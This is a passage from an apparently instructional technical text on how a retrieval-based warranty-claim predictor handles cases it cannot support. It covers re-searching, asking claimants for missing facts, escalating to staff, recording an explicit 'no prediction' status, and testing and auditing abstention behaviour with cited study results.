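When the gate stops a prediction, the system still has to reply to the claimant. It can search again, ask for a missing fact, answer the part of the question that the precedents support, pass the claim to an employee, or say that it has no prediction and stop. It makes sense to consider these options roughly in that order, because searching again takes less time than having an employee review the claim. But each option helps only with certain kinds of missing support.

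### Searching again

A second search is worthwhile if the first one probably missed something. A claimant who writes that "the rubber ring round the drum has perished" may get poor matches because the stored decisions say "door seal", and rewording the query could fix that. If the missing material isn't in the store, searching other sources can help. For the laundrette claim, the system could search the retailer's warranty documents, find the clause that limits cover to household use, and correctly predict "rejected".

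In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Yan, Gu and colleagues automated this kind of second attempt. A small model scores how relevant each retrieved document is to the question. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the documents and filters out their irrelevant passages. If every document scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both the retrieved documents and a web search.

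With a Llama 2 model, this raised accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 50.5% to 54.9%. Adding web results to every question without the correction step raised it to only 52.2%. Leaving out the filtering lowered accuracy to 49.8%, so removing irrelevant text was at least as important as finding new text.

Their procedure always gives an answer, even if the web search also fails. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, repeated the PopQA test with a different model, and the results suggest how much an option to abstain could have helped. Overall accuracy rose from 51.4% to 54.4% in a single run, but accuracy varied greatly with the relevance verdict.

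| Verdict on the retrieved documents | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 754 | 78.1% |
| Unclear | 379 | 19.3% |
| Irrelevant | 252 | 36.1% |

If the system had abstained on the "unclear" and "irrelevant" groups, it would have lost about 164 right answers and avoided about 467 wrong ones. Selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers, would have fallen from 45.6% to 21.9%, with the system answering 54% of questions. Adding a Wikipedia search instead of abstaining raised accuracy in the "unclear" group to only 23.0%, and overall accuracy fell to 53.2%.

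The relevance verdict is also a weak substitute for a sufficiency check. For questions about someone's religion, the most common verdict was "relevant", but the system answered only 5% of those questions correctly. In nine examples that Yalavarthi examined closely, the scoring model relied mainly on whether names in the question matched names in the document. It rated the documents "unclear" for 88.3% of a set of science questions, which seldom name anyone. The retailer should run its own sufficiency check on whatever a second search returns.

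### Trying again with the same evidence

Earlier work looked for ways to recover withheld answers without gathering new information. In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) tested BERT-mini, a very small model that picks answers out of a supplied passage, on 11 sets of questions. When BERT-mini abstained, a second model re-examined its ten most probable answers and estimated whether each was right. The system combined the two models' scores and answered if the result passed the original threshold.

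On SQuAD, the dataset used for training, the second look raised coverage from 62.6% to 72.4% at a threshold of 0.54, but it also raised selective risk from 19.9% to 21.8%. The fair comparison is with lowering the threshold to reach the same coverage, which gives a selective risk of 22.6%, or 0.8 percentage points more than the second look. The paper's headline "risk improvement" of 21.81 is the sum of such differences over about 50 thresholds, so the average improvement is about 0.4 points.

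The extra answers were also much less reliable than the others. The system answered about ten more questions in every 100 and got about 34% of those wrong. Under the retailer's costs, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of error is below 20%, so withholding all of the extra answers would be better than giving them all.

At a threshold of 0.5, the system answered 1,110 of the 3,411 questions it had at first declined to answer. In 924 of those 1,110 cases, it gave the answer it had withheld, now with a higher score. It changed its answer in the other 186, which raised the number of correct answers among them from 87 to 116.

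Varshney and Baral also tried showing a person the two most probable answers instead of abstaining. With a threshold of 0.8, the system offered no right answer on 26.3% of questions, compared with 34.2% when it always gave one answer. This can't help with a warranty claim, because the only possible answers are "upheld" and "rejected", so showing both gives the claimant no information.

### When to give up searching

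Each failed search makes it less likely that the next one will succeed. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, express this with two quantities. Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the missing information, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

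Wang and colleagues assume that a successful search always finds correct information. A real system has to rely on a sufficiency checker, which makes mistakes. Suppose $p$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.6, and the checker passes 5% of insufficient sets.

| Search | Finds a suitable precedent | Wrongly passes an unsuitable set |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30.0% | 3.5% |
| Second | 17.1% | 4.1% |
| Third | 8.3% | 4.6% |
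| Fourth | 3.6% | 4.8% |

By the fourth search, a pass is more likely to be the checker's mistake than a real find. For the scooter claim, where $p$ might be 0.05, this is already true of the first search. Searching further at that point mostly gives the checker more chances to make a mistake, and lowering the standard after each failure would make a mistaken pass even more likely.

Reworded queries often return the same documents, which violates the formula's assumption that searches are independent. In one example from *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), twelve rounds of searching returned only 28 different documents across 60 results and never reached the two most important parts of the question.

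Systems that choose their own searches tend to keep searching for too long. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Giving the models a search tool raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse.

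One reason may be that documents rarely mention that something is unknown. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when everything they retrieved indicated that the question had no answer, but at most 20% of the time when everything seemed to support an answer. Across six of the models, telling them that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised it to 63.4%. Each change lowered accuracy by less than two points.

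Training a model to search can make it abstain much less often. In *EchoSpec* (2026), a small Qwen model abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. After 100 steps of search training, it abstained on 3% to 14%.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* that telling a model to stop after several useless results doesn't work reliably. They gave seven agents, which are models that choose their own next step, a search tool that returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents labelled those results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest. Models followed a written stopping rule only partly, if at all, and the three that were shown a running count of useless results didn't use it to decide when to stop.

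The successful approach was a rule in the surrounding program that removed the search option after five useless results in a row. In that study, the model then answered from memory, which suits general knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 170 of the 284 questions where the rule applied. The warranty system should use the same kind of rule, but abstain instead of answering from memory. The best limit will also differ, because the researchers chose five for a tool that recovered after at most three failures or not at all.

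So the retailer should set a fixed number of searches in the program, perhaps two or three, and apply the same checks after each one. It should also calibrate its confidence threshold on the whole process, because claims that pass on the second attempt are probably harder than those that pass on the first.

### Asking for a fact or answering in part

When only the user knows the missing fact, the system should return a short question, because searching can't find the answer. Xie and colleagues' models did worst on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. They abstained on 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it.

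The warranty system should ask the claimant for a missing fact if the claimant is likely to know it and different answers would lead to different replies. For example, if a claim doesn't mention where the washing machine is, the system should ask, "Is the machine in a home or a business?" No question to the claimant would help with the scooter claim, because the system's store of past decisions would still contain none about scooters. Questions should also be neutral, because one like "You do use it at home, don't you?" encourages the claimant to give the answer that gets the claim approved.

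In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent that asks a question can continue with other parts of the task while it waits for an answer, and it withdraws the question if a search finds the answer first. They show that an agent with more other work to do can do better by asking sooner. The warranty system could check the dates while it waits to hear where the machine is.

A partial answer is useful when the precedents settle some points but not the outcome. If the warranty documents were unavailable, the system could tell the laundrette's owner that she reported the fault in time and that the retailer has upheld claims about this seal in homes. It could add that it found no decision about a business. She might read the two favourable points as a favourable prediction, so the system should begin by saying that it can't predict the outcome and leave out supported points that don't help her decide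 what to do.

### Passing the case to a person

An employee can read the scooter's warranty, phone the manufacturer or make a decision that becomes the first scooter precedent. The retailer pays for the employee's time, so the system should send the claim with the retrieved decisions, the check that failed and a note of what is missing. It is less clear whether the employee should also see the model's withheld draft.

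Experiments on advice in general suggest leaving it out. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some people could consult an AI model, and others saw its advice automatically. The researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong.

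The table shows the share of responses in which people declined to answer. In the experiments with stakes, people gained $0.10 for a right answer and lost $0.10 for a wrong one.

| Experiment | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, recorded advice | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% |
| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% |
| 3, stakes with reminders | 41% | 8% |
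| 4, automatic advice, no stakes | 35% | 1% |
| 4, automatic advice, stakes | 39% | 7% |

Without stakes, people with access to the advice answered more questions but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. So some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. With stakes, confidence was 37.7 without advice and 73.5 with it, which fits the abstract's claim that it "nearly doubled". Without stakes, confidence was 29.6 without advice and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high.

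These results don't come from a retrieval system, and the participants weren't trained claims staff. The advice was nearly always wrong by design, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when advice is usually right. The stakes were also tiny. Still, the drop is large and consistent enough that a builder shouldn't count on a reviewer to doubt a confident draft. A cautious retailer would have the employee form a view before seeing the draft, if they see it at all.

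If no employee is available and nothing else would help, the system should report that it has no prediction and stop. This leaves the claimant without an answer, but she can still look for one elsewhere.

### Why not give a probability instead?

A forecaster might object that a system never needs to abstain, because abstaining withholds even the estimates that someone who knows little can give. These include a probability near 50%, a wide range for a quantity, and the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurs in cases of the same general kind.

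Scoring rules seem to support this view. A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, or squared error. If the outcome is "upheld" with probability $\pi$, a forecast of $f$ has an expected penalty of

$$\pi(1-f)^2 + (1-\pi)f^2 = \pi(1-\pi) + (f-\pi)^2$$

The second term is zero when $f = \pi$, so forecasting $\pi$ minimizes the expected penalty. Suppose 70% of all decisions in the store were "upheld" and a forecaster applies this rate to the scooter. If 70% is right for scooters, the expected penalty is 0.21. It would be 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and about 0.27 for an overconfident 95%. On this view, the forecaster should report 70% and let the claimant decide how to use it.

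The weak point is the assumption that 70% is right for scooters. A base rate needs a *reference class*, the group of cases whose outcomes are counted. Suppose the retailer upheld 70% of all claims, 45% of claims about batteries and 20% of claims about overheating. The scooter fire resembles the cases in each group, and the store contains no scooter decisions to show which group is the best guide. If the true rate for scooters is 30%, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The scoring rule rewards reporting a belief honestly whether or not the belief is well founded.

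A forecast of 50% avoids the worst penalties, but readers may take it as a finding. The system could return "There is a 50% chance that your claim will succeed" because it found 1,000 scooter disputes of which the retailer upheld half, or because it has no information about scooters. A claimant can't tell which, and she might reasonably pay for an expert report in the first case and wait for more information in the second.

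The objection is still right that a person who has to act today will act on some probability, even if only implicitly, and could average the three rates to get one. But she can do that herself if the reply accurately describes what the store contains, and then she will know that the number is a guess.

A labelled base rate is the better output when the case clearly belongs to a class with enough records and the system abstained for another reason. Suppose the model's drafts predict different outcomes for a dispute over a coffee machine with an odd fault. The system could reply that the retailer upheld 54 of its 120 past coffee-machine disputes, or 45%, and that it can't tell whether this claim is stronger or weaker than usual. The count and the class let the claimant judge how much the figure applies to her. The same format would mislead the laundrette's owner, because all the cases counted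 would come from homes.

### Two replies about the scooter

Here is a reply that speculates behind a disclaimer:

> I can't guarantee an outcome, but your claim will probably be upheld, based on similar past disputes. In one, the retailer accepted responsibility for an appliance that overheated. It would help to keep your receipt and any photographs of the damage.

The disclaimer would fit any claim, so it gives no warning that this one has no support. The "comparable case" is about a tumble dryer. A claimant will probably remember "probably be upheld" and act on it.

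A reply that abstains could read:

> I can't predict how your claim will end. I searched the retailer's past decisions on household appliances and found none about electric scooters or battery fires. The closest ones concern a tumble dryer and a vacuum cleaner, and they don't show how the retailer would treat your claim. That doesn't mean your claim is weak. The scooter's warranty terms or a past decision about a scooter battery would help. I've sent your claim to the claims team.

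The first sentence states the abstention so that a hurried reader won't miss it. The reply then lists what the system searched, so the claimant or an employee can notice if it searched the wrong place. It also lists the specific documents that are missing, because a general request for "more information" would lead the claimant to send more details about the fire, which wouldn't help. The sentence about the claims team belongs only if the system has really sent them the claim. The last sentence is for people who will read "can't predict" as a polite "no".

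### An explicit "no prediction" value

Other programs may also use the result. Suppose the retailer's finance software sets aside £300 for each open claim, multiplied by the probability that the claim will succeed. If the predictor abstains on 100 scooter claims and records each abstention as 0.5, the software sets aside £15,000. If it records them as 0, the software sets aside nothing. In either case, nobody reading the accounts could tell that the system had made no forecast.

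An abstention written in prose is no safer, because a program that looks for the word "upheld" would find it in "I can't predict whether your claim will be upheld". Using a language model to interpret the reply would help, but not enough. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check which of their participants' responses declined to answer, but dropped the plan because both models were unreliable at it. Xie and colleagues used a model to judge answers and abstentions, and it agreed with human raters 84% of the time.

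The gate already knows that it stopped the prediction, so it should record this directly:

```
status:     no_prediction
reason:     out_of_domain
searched:   household appliance decisions
missing:    scooter warranty terms; scooter battery decisions
next_step:  claims_team
```

The record has no probability field, so a program that tries to read one will fail visibly. An empty field might turn into a zero or drop out of an average unnoticed. The finance team then has to choose a rule for claims without a prediction, such as setting aside a fixed amount, and everyone can see that the amount is an assumption.

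The status should have different values for a policy refusal and a technical fault. If the system couldn't process a claim because the search engine was down, the claim needs another attempt rather than a scooter precedent. The program can also build the claimant's reply from the same record, so that the model can't add a prediction such as "but it will probably be upheld".

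## Testing the system before and after release

The retailer's system now has a distance check, a sufficiency check, a confidence threshold and a reply for claims it can't predict. Before release, the retailer should test all of these together on claims for which it already knows whether the system should answer, and report the results separately for each kind of claim, because the system can decline correctly on one kind and fail on another.

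### Four sets of cases

| Set | Warranty example | Right behaviour | Likely cause of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In domain and answerable | Failed door seal in a home | Answer | Checks are too strict, or the model misreads the claim |
| Far out of domain | Battery fire in a scooter | Abstain | The distance check doesn't work |
| Near miss | Failed door seal in a laundrette | Abstain | The system follows similar precedents that don't settle the claim |
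| Support removed | Failed door seal in a home, after staff delete the decisions that settle it | Abstain | The model guesses or relies on loosely related decisions |

The answerable set can come from past claims that aren't in the store, kept in the customers' own words. It should include some unusually worded claims, because a similarity check may wrongly reject them. The far set is the easiest to build, but it needs some real, messy queries as well as tidy ones, since distance gates did much worse on a real attack on a chatbot than on clean queries from other domains.

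For near misses, staff can take a supported claim and change one fact that decides the outcome, such as the place of use or who carried out an earlier repair. They can also add real claims that once misled them. For the last set, staff must delete every precedent that settles the claim. If they delete only one of the four upheld door-seal decisions, the other three still support a prediction.

A test with only answerable and far cases makes a gate look better than it is. The small models in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* had a similar problem. With an instruction to abstain if necessary, they answered at most 3% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% on average when one passage supported a wrong answer, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. A builder who tested only missing evidence would have thought the instruction was enough.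 (A planted falsehood is a different problem from the laundrette's accurate but inapplicable precedents, so the retailer still needs its own near misses.)

The system also shouldn't be able to recognise unanswerable cases from their wording. *DeclineCraft* uses questions about the video game *Minecraft* and an evidence store of wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Its unanswerable questions concern features that the wiki documented later. The researchers dropped questions containing clues such as "new" or "recently", and allowed at most ten questions per page so that a few topics wouldn't dominate. The retailer could similarly rebuild its evidence store as it stood a year ago and test the system on claims about products launched since.

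### Removing the source

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, tested how their system, Munin, responds when the supporting document is missing. Munin answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers, searching and reading repeatedly before it answers. They asked it 50 biology questions twice, once with the full collection and once without the 49 source papers. They also asked it about 100 references that don't exist.

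Each cell gives the coverage, followed by the error rate among the answers.

| Test | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source present, web search on (199 questions) | 93.5%, 7.0% | 92.5%, 5.4% | 62.8%, 10.4% |
| Source present, web search off (50) | 70%, 8.6% | 58%, 6.9% | 50%, 20% |
| Source removed, web search off (50) | 14%, 71.4% | 8%, 50% | 6%, 33.3% |
| Fabricated references, web search on (100) | 2%, not measured | 0%, no answers | 28%, not measured |

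The system answered far fewer questions once the source was gone. The error rates in that row mean little because they are based on only seven, four and three answers. The 28% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, is also misleading because 20 of those 28 replies contained no text.

With Qwen3.8, the system abstained on 92% of the questions when their source was missing, but it also abstained on 42% of the same questions when the source was there. A fairer measure uses only the 27 questions it answered correctly with the source. Without the source, it abstained on 24 of these, answered two correctly and got one wrong. With Qwen3.6, it abstained on 28 of 32 and got three wrong. These are good results, although the numbers are small and the test doesn't include near misses.

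A removal test is invalid if the system can still find the removed documents, which is easy to overlook. Fischer and colleagues turned off web search so that the system couldn't find the missing papers online. They had also added a second search index after designing the test, and it contained text from the removed papers until they noticed. The retailer should therefore check before each run that none of the system's searches can find the deleted decisions.

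### Labelling the cases

Two reviewers should label each case independently, without seeing the system's prediction or how the claim ended. They should judge whether the store supports a definite answer, not whether the claim has one. They should search the store themselves, because the system's search can miss relevant decisions. In *DeclineCraft*, the standard search returned the passage containing the answer for 91.0% of the answerable questions. If the system abstains when the search has missed that passage, the gate may have judged the retrieved text correctly, and the builder needs to fix the search. To identify such cases, the reviewers should record separately whether the store supports an answer and whether the retrieved decisions do.

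The retailer should then measure how well the reviewers agree. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most cases have the same label. If two reviewers each marked a random 95% of claims as supported, they would agree on about 90% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that, out of 100 claims, both reviewers mark 62 as supported and 26 as unsupported, the first alone marks seven as supported, and the second alone marks five. Observed agreement is 0.88. The first reviewer marked 69 as supported and the second 67, so chance agreement is 0.69 × 0.67 + 0.31 × 0.33 = 0.56, and kappa is 0.72. The reviewers should discuss the 12 disagreements, and will often find that the rule for "supported" is unclear. If they still can't agree, a third person can decide, or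 the retailer can report those claims separately.

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had a language model write unanswerable requests for a given store. Three of the researchers then checked 100 requests for each of two datasets and judged that 92% fitted their intended category, with average agreement scores of 0.85 and 0.88. But they also saw the model's explanation of why each request fitted, which may have made them more likely to agree.

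Someone also has to label the replies. The warranty system makes this easy by recording "no_prediction" explicitly, but most published tests use a language model to classify free text. *AbstentionBench* reports that its judge matched human labels 88% of the time. The judge in *DeclineCraft* matched the majority of three people on 96% of 70 replies. People can also disagree with each other. When the same three people scored the accuracy of 30 answers, their average kappa was 0.42 with each other and 0.66 with the model judges.

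*DeclineCraft* also separately counts replies that claim, without support, that an item doesn't exist. These can look like abstentions. For example, when asked about copper horse armour, which the wiki first documented after the cut-off, one model answered that the item doesn't exist and therefore gives 0 armour points. The warranty system would make the same mistake if it found no scooter decisions and therefore told the scooter's owner that the retailer doesn't cover scooters.

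### What separate sets have shown

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions of six kinds, including questions with false premises, outdated answers or missing context. Models from 2024 and early 2025 abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but on a set of medical questions they almost never abstained when they should have. Averaging over the datasets would hide this gap. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. These models are old now, and the benchmark doesn't test retrieval from a builder's own document store.

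Peng and colleagues' test does depend on the store. With GPT-4o, their system responded acceptably to 81% of requests about facts missing from one store, but to only 17% of requests that left out a necessary detail. Their results also show why a test needs answerable questions. On MuSiQue's multi-fact questions, one change to the prompt raised acceptable replies to unanswerable requests from 61.7% to 85.8% but lowered correct answers to answerable questions from 49.0% to 44.0%. Another prompt raised acceptable replies to 88.0% but lowered correct answers to 16.0%.

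Newer models still differ widely in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as one option. They asked each question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. The table gives the abstention rates for six of the models.

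| Model | Correct answer present | Correct answer removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 points |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 points |

Removing the correct answer raised Claude Fable 5.1's abstention rate by 10.8 points but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 5's, even though Sonnet looks more careful if judged only by the middle column. Only the increases for Fable and Astra were statistically clear after the researchers corrected for testing eight models.

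The questions were hard, so a model that abstained when the correct answer was present may not have known it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks, addresses this with an additional measure of abstention that includes only pairs where the model completed the task it was supposed to do. Fischer and colleagues similarly looked only at questions that Munin had answered correctly with the source. The Arctic test also involved no retrieval, and no expert reviewed its questions, so the retailer can learn little from it about how these models would treat the retailer's precedents.

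### An audit of the warranty system

Suppose the retailer tests 100 answerable claims and 100 unsupported ones, first without the sufficiency check. It counts every answer to an unsupported claim as an error, even if the guess is right. It counts an abstention on an answerable claim as correct if the withheld draft answer was wrong.

| Set | Correct answers | Errors | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions |
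|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 84 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Far out of domain | 0 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Near miss | 0 | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Support removed | 0 | 31 | 69 | 0 |

On the first two sets, the system makes the right decision on 188 of 200 claims, or 94%. A retailer that tested only these sets would probably release the system. But it answers 78 of the 100 near misses. Here are the results with the sufficiency check.

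| Set | Correct answers | Errors | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 78 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Far out of domain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Near miss | 0 | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| Support removed | 0 | 9 | 91 | 0 |

The check prevents 60 of the 78 errors on near misses but causes six more needless abstentions on answerable claims. Because the test included only 100 near misses, the true error rate on them with the check could be between about 11% and 27%, so the retailer may want a larger set before it makes any promises.

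To estimate how the system will do in practice, the retailer has to weight each test set by how common that kind of claim is. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, 900 are answerable, 50 are far out of domain, 30 are near misses and 20 lack support for another reason. The last column of the next table describes a system that abstains on everything. As before, an error costs 10 and an abstention costs 2.

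| Measure | No sufficiency check | Sufficiency check | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, answerable and far sets | 94% | 92% | 55% |
| Right decisions, all four sets equally | 70% | 89% | 77% |
| Right decisions, expected mix of claims | 87% | 85% | 18% |
| Near misses answered | 78% | 18% | 0% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | 1,017 | 870 | 2,000 |

With the expected mix of claims, the system makes a larger share of right decisions without the sufficiency check. The check reduces errors on near misses, but these are rare, and it adds needless abstentions in the largest group of claims. Total harm is still lower with the check, because an error does five times as much harm as an abstention.

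The system that always abstains gives no wrong answers and handles all three unsupported sets perfectly. If the four sets are weighted equally, it looks better than the version without the sufficiency check, but it is useless because it never answers a question. The 100-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) cannot reveal this problem, because abstention is the right response to every question. GPT-4o scored 100% after an instruction to abstain, but a program that always printed "I don't know" would get the same score.

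Adding answerable questions doesn't solve the problem if the results go into one poorly chosen score. Peng and colleagues use a combined score that weights correct answers at 0.7 and acceptable replies to unanswerable requests at 0.3. A system that acceptably declined every request would score 0.30, slightly more than the 0.292 their system scored with Gemini Pro on MuSiQue. They advise users to choose weights for their own application, but the retailer should still look at each set's results before combining them.

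### Comparing versions fairly

With the expected mix of claims, the warranty system without the check answers about 822 of 1,000 claims and makes 66 errors. With the check, it answers 736 and makes 34 errors. Some of the drop in errors could come simply from answering fewer claims, since even abstaining at random reduces the number of errors.

In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more right answers, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to answer. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

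The retailer should therefore raise the first version's confidence threshold until it also answers 736 claims, and then compare errors. If the first version still makes 52 errors, the sufficiency check prevents 18 that a stricter threshold would not, probably because the model is confident about many near misses. The retailer should also run each version more than once. Fischer and colleagues tested a model without their search tools on the same 199 questions on two consecutive days, and its accuracy differed by 3.5 points.

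The final test needs cases that nobody used to build or adjust the system. Suppose a builder tries 20 settings on the same 100 near misses, and every setting has a true error rate of 20%. If the results varied independently, the best of the 20 would show an error rate of about 13% by luck alone. The retailer should use one group of claims to design the checks, another to set the threshold and a third for the final test.

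Related claims must stay in the same group. If the home claim is in the design group and its laundrette version is in the test group, the builder has in effect already seen the test. It also helps to keep a whole type of near miss, such as repairs by unauthorised mechanics, out of the design group, to test whether the system can handle a distinction nobody prepared it for. Once the builder studies the failures in the final test and fixes them, those cases belong to the design group, and the next version needs new test cases.

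### Reviewing claims after release

The test sets represent the claims the retailer expected, so employees should review random samples of both answers and abstentions after release. They should decide whether the stored evidence supports an answer before they see what the system did. If they review only complaints, they will miss unsupported predictions that happened to be right and people who gave up without complaining.

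Suppose the system answers 740 claims in a week and abstains on 260, and employees review 40 of each. If two of the 40 answers lack support, the estimated rate of unsupported answers is 5%, or 37 of that week's answers, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. After four similar weeks, with eight unsupported answers out of 160, the range narrows to about 2% to 10%. Employees can also review extra claims close to the threshold, where a small adjustment would change the decision, but they should leave these out of the estimate because they aren't a random sample.

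Employees review the sampled abstentions and record whether the store supported an answer and whether the withheld draft was correct. Without this review, a rise in needless abstentions is easy to miss, because claimants rarely know that the system could have helped them.

The retailer should also watch how the scores are distributed. If 10% of claims normally fall below the similarity cut-off, a week with 1,000 claims should have about 100 below it, and chance alone would seldom take the number above 120. A jump to 160 suggests something has changed, such as the launch of the scooters. Claims like these can push the error rate over its promised limit if they get past the gate, so employees should read some of them straight away.

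To find out whether the claims or the system changed, the retailer can run a fixed set of old claims through the system every night. If their scores change too, the cause is in the system. But similarity scores are little help in detecting near misses. A sudden increase in laundrette claims would hardly change the distribution of scores, because they score almost the same as home claims. The retailer has to rely on the sufficiency check's failure rate and the human reviews to notice such claims.

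### Recalibrating after a change

A new embedding model requires new similarity cut-offs. Fischer and colleagues set Munin's similarity cut-off for papers from outside the collection at 0.62, using 30 retrieved items with similarities between about 0.57 and 0.77. They warn that a group with a different model or field has to set its own cut-off.

The retailer must also embed every stored decision again. In Munin, searching old embeddings with a query embedded by the new model returns wrong or empty results without an error message. Munin therefore checks at startup that the old and new embeddings have the same length, and does not start if they differ. This check would miss a switch between two models whose embeddings have the same length, so the retailer should also store the model's name with the embeddings.

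Changes that seem like improvements can make abstention worse. *DeclineCraft* tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models with their reasoning mode both on and off. Letting a model ask for up to two more searches significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Rewriting queries and reordering the results lowered correct abstention for all 12 models tested. The retailer should run all four sets again after changing the search, the model or the prompt.

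Sometimes the test is faulty. When Fischer and colleagues first tried gpt-oss-20b, its accuracy was 46.7%, partly because their scoring program didn't recognise answers in bold type. After they fixed this and an error in how the system read the names of its tools, accuracy rose to 56.3%.

Adding to the retrieval store can also make the test labels out of date. Once the retailer adds the warranty's terms of use, the right prediction for the laundrette claim is "rejected". If the claim is still labelled "abstain", the test will count a correct prediction as an error. After each large addition, reviewers should relabel the test cases that the new material affects and write new near misses. The retailer must also keep the test claims out of the store.

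### Deciding what to add to the store

Abstentions show what the store lacks. Munin logs each request for a paper it can't find as a gap in its collection, and keeps these gaps separate from papers it has but can't read. Every night, it also groups its papers by embedding similarity so that the operators can see if the subject matter shifts.

The retailer can apply the same kind of grouping to the claims on which its system abstained, which might number 300 in a month. A language model can suggest a name for each group from the claims nearest the group's centre, and an employee can check the name.

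| Group | Abstentions | What is missing | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter batteries | 120 | Decisions about scooters | Add employees' decisions, with their reasons |
| Business use | 45 | Terms of use | Add one document |
| Misread dates | 40 | Nothing | Fix how the system reads dates |
| Earlier repairs | 30 | Rules on unauthorised repairs | Add the rules |
| No clear group | 65 | Various | Leave for now |

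The largest group isn't necessarily the best place to start. One document may settle all 45 business claims, while the scooter claims will need several decisions because batteries fail for different reasons. The misread dates need no new material. Claims that don't fit a group should stay separate, as they do in Munin's map, because adding them to the nearest group would make that group's gap look larger than it is.

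Before adding scooter decisions, the retailer should set aside some scooter claims for testing. If the system still abstains on them afterwards, the new decisions may not cover the right facts. If it starts answering all of them, reviewers should check for new near misses, such as a scooter that someone rented out.

These groups include only claims that the gate stopped. A laundrette claim that wrongly received a prediction won't appear in them, so the retailer should also group the unsupported answers that its reviewers find.
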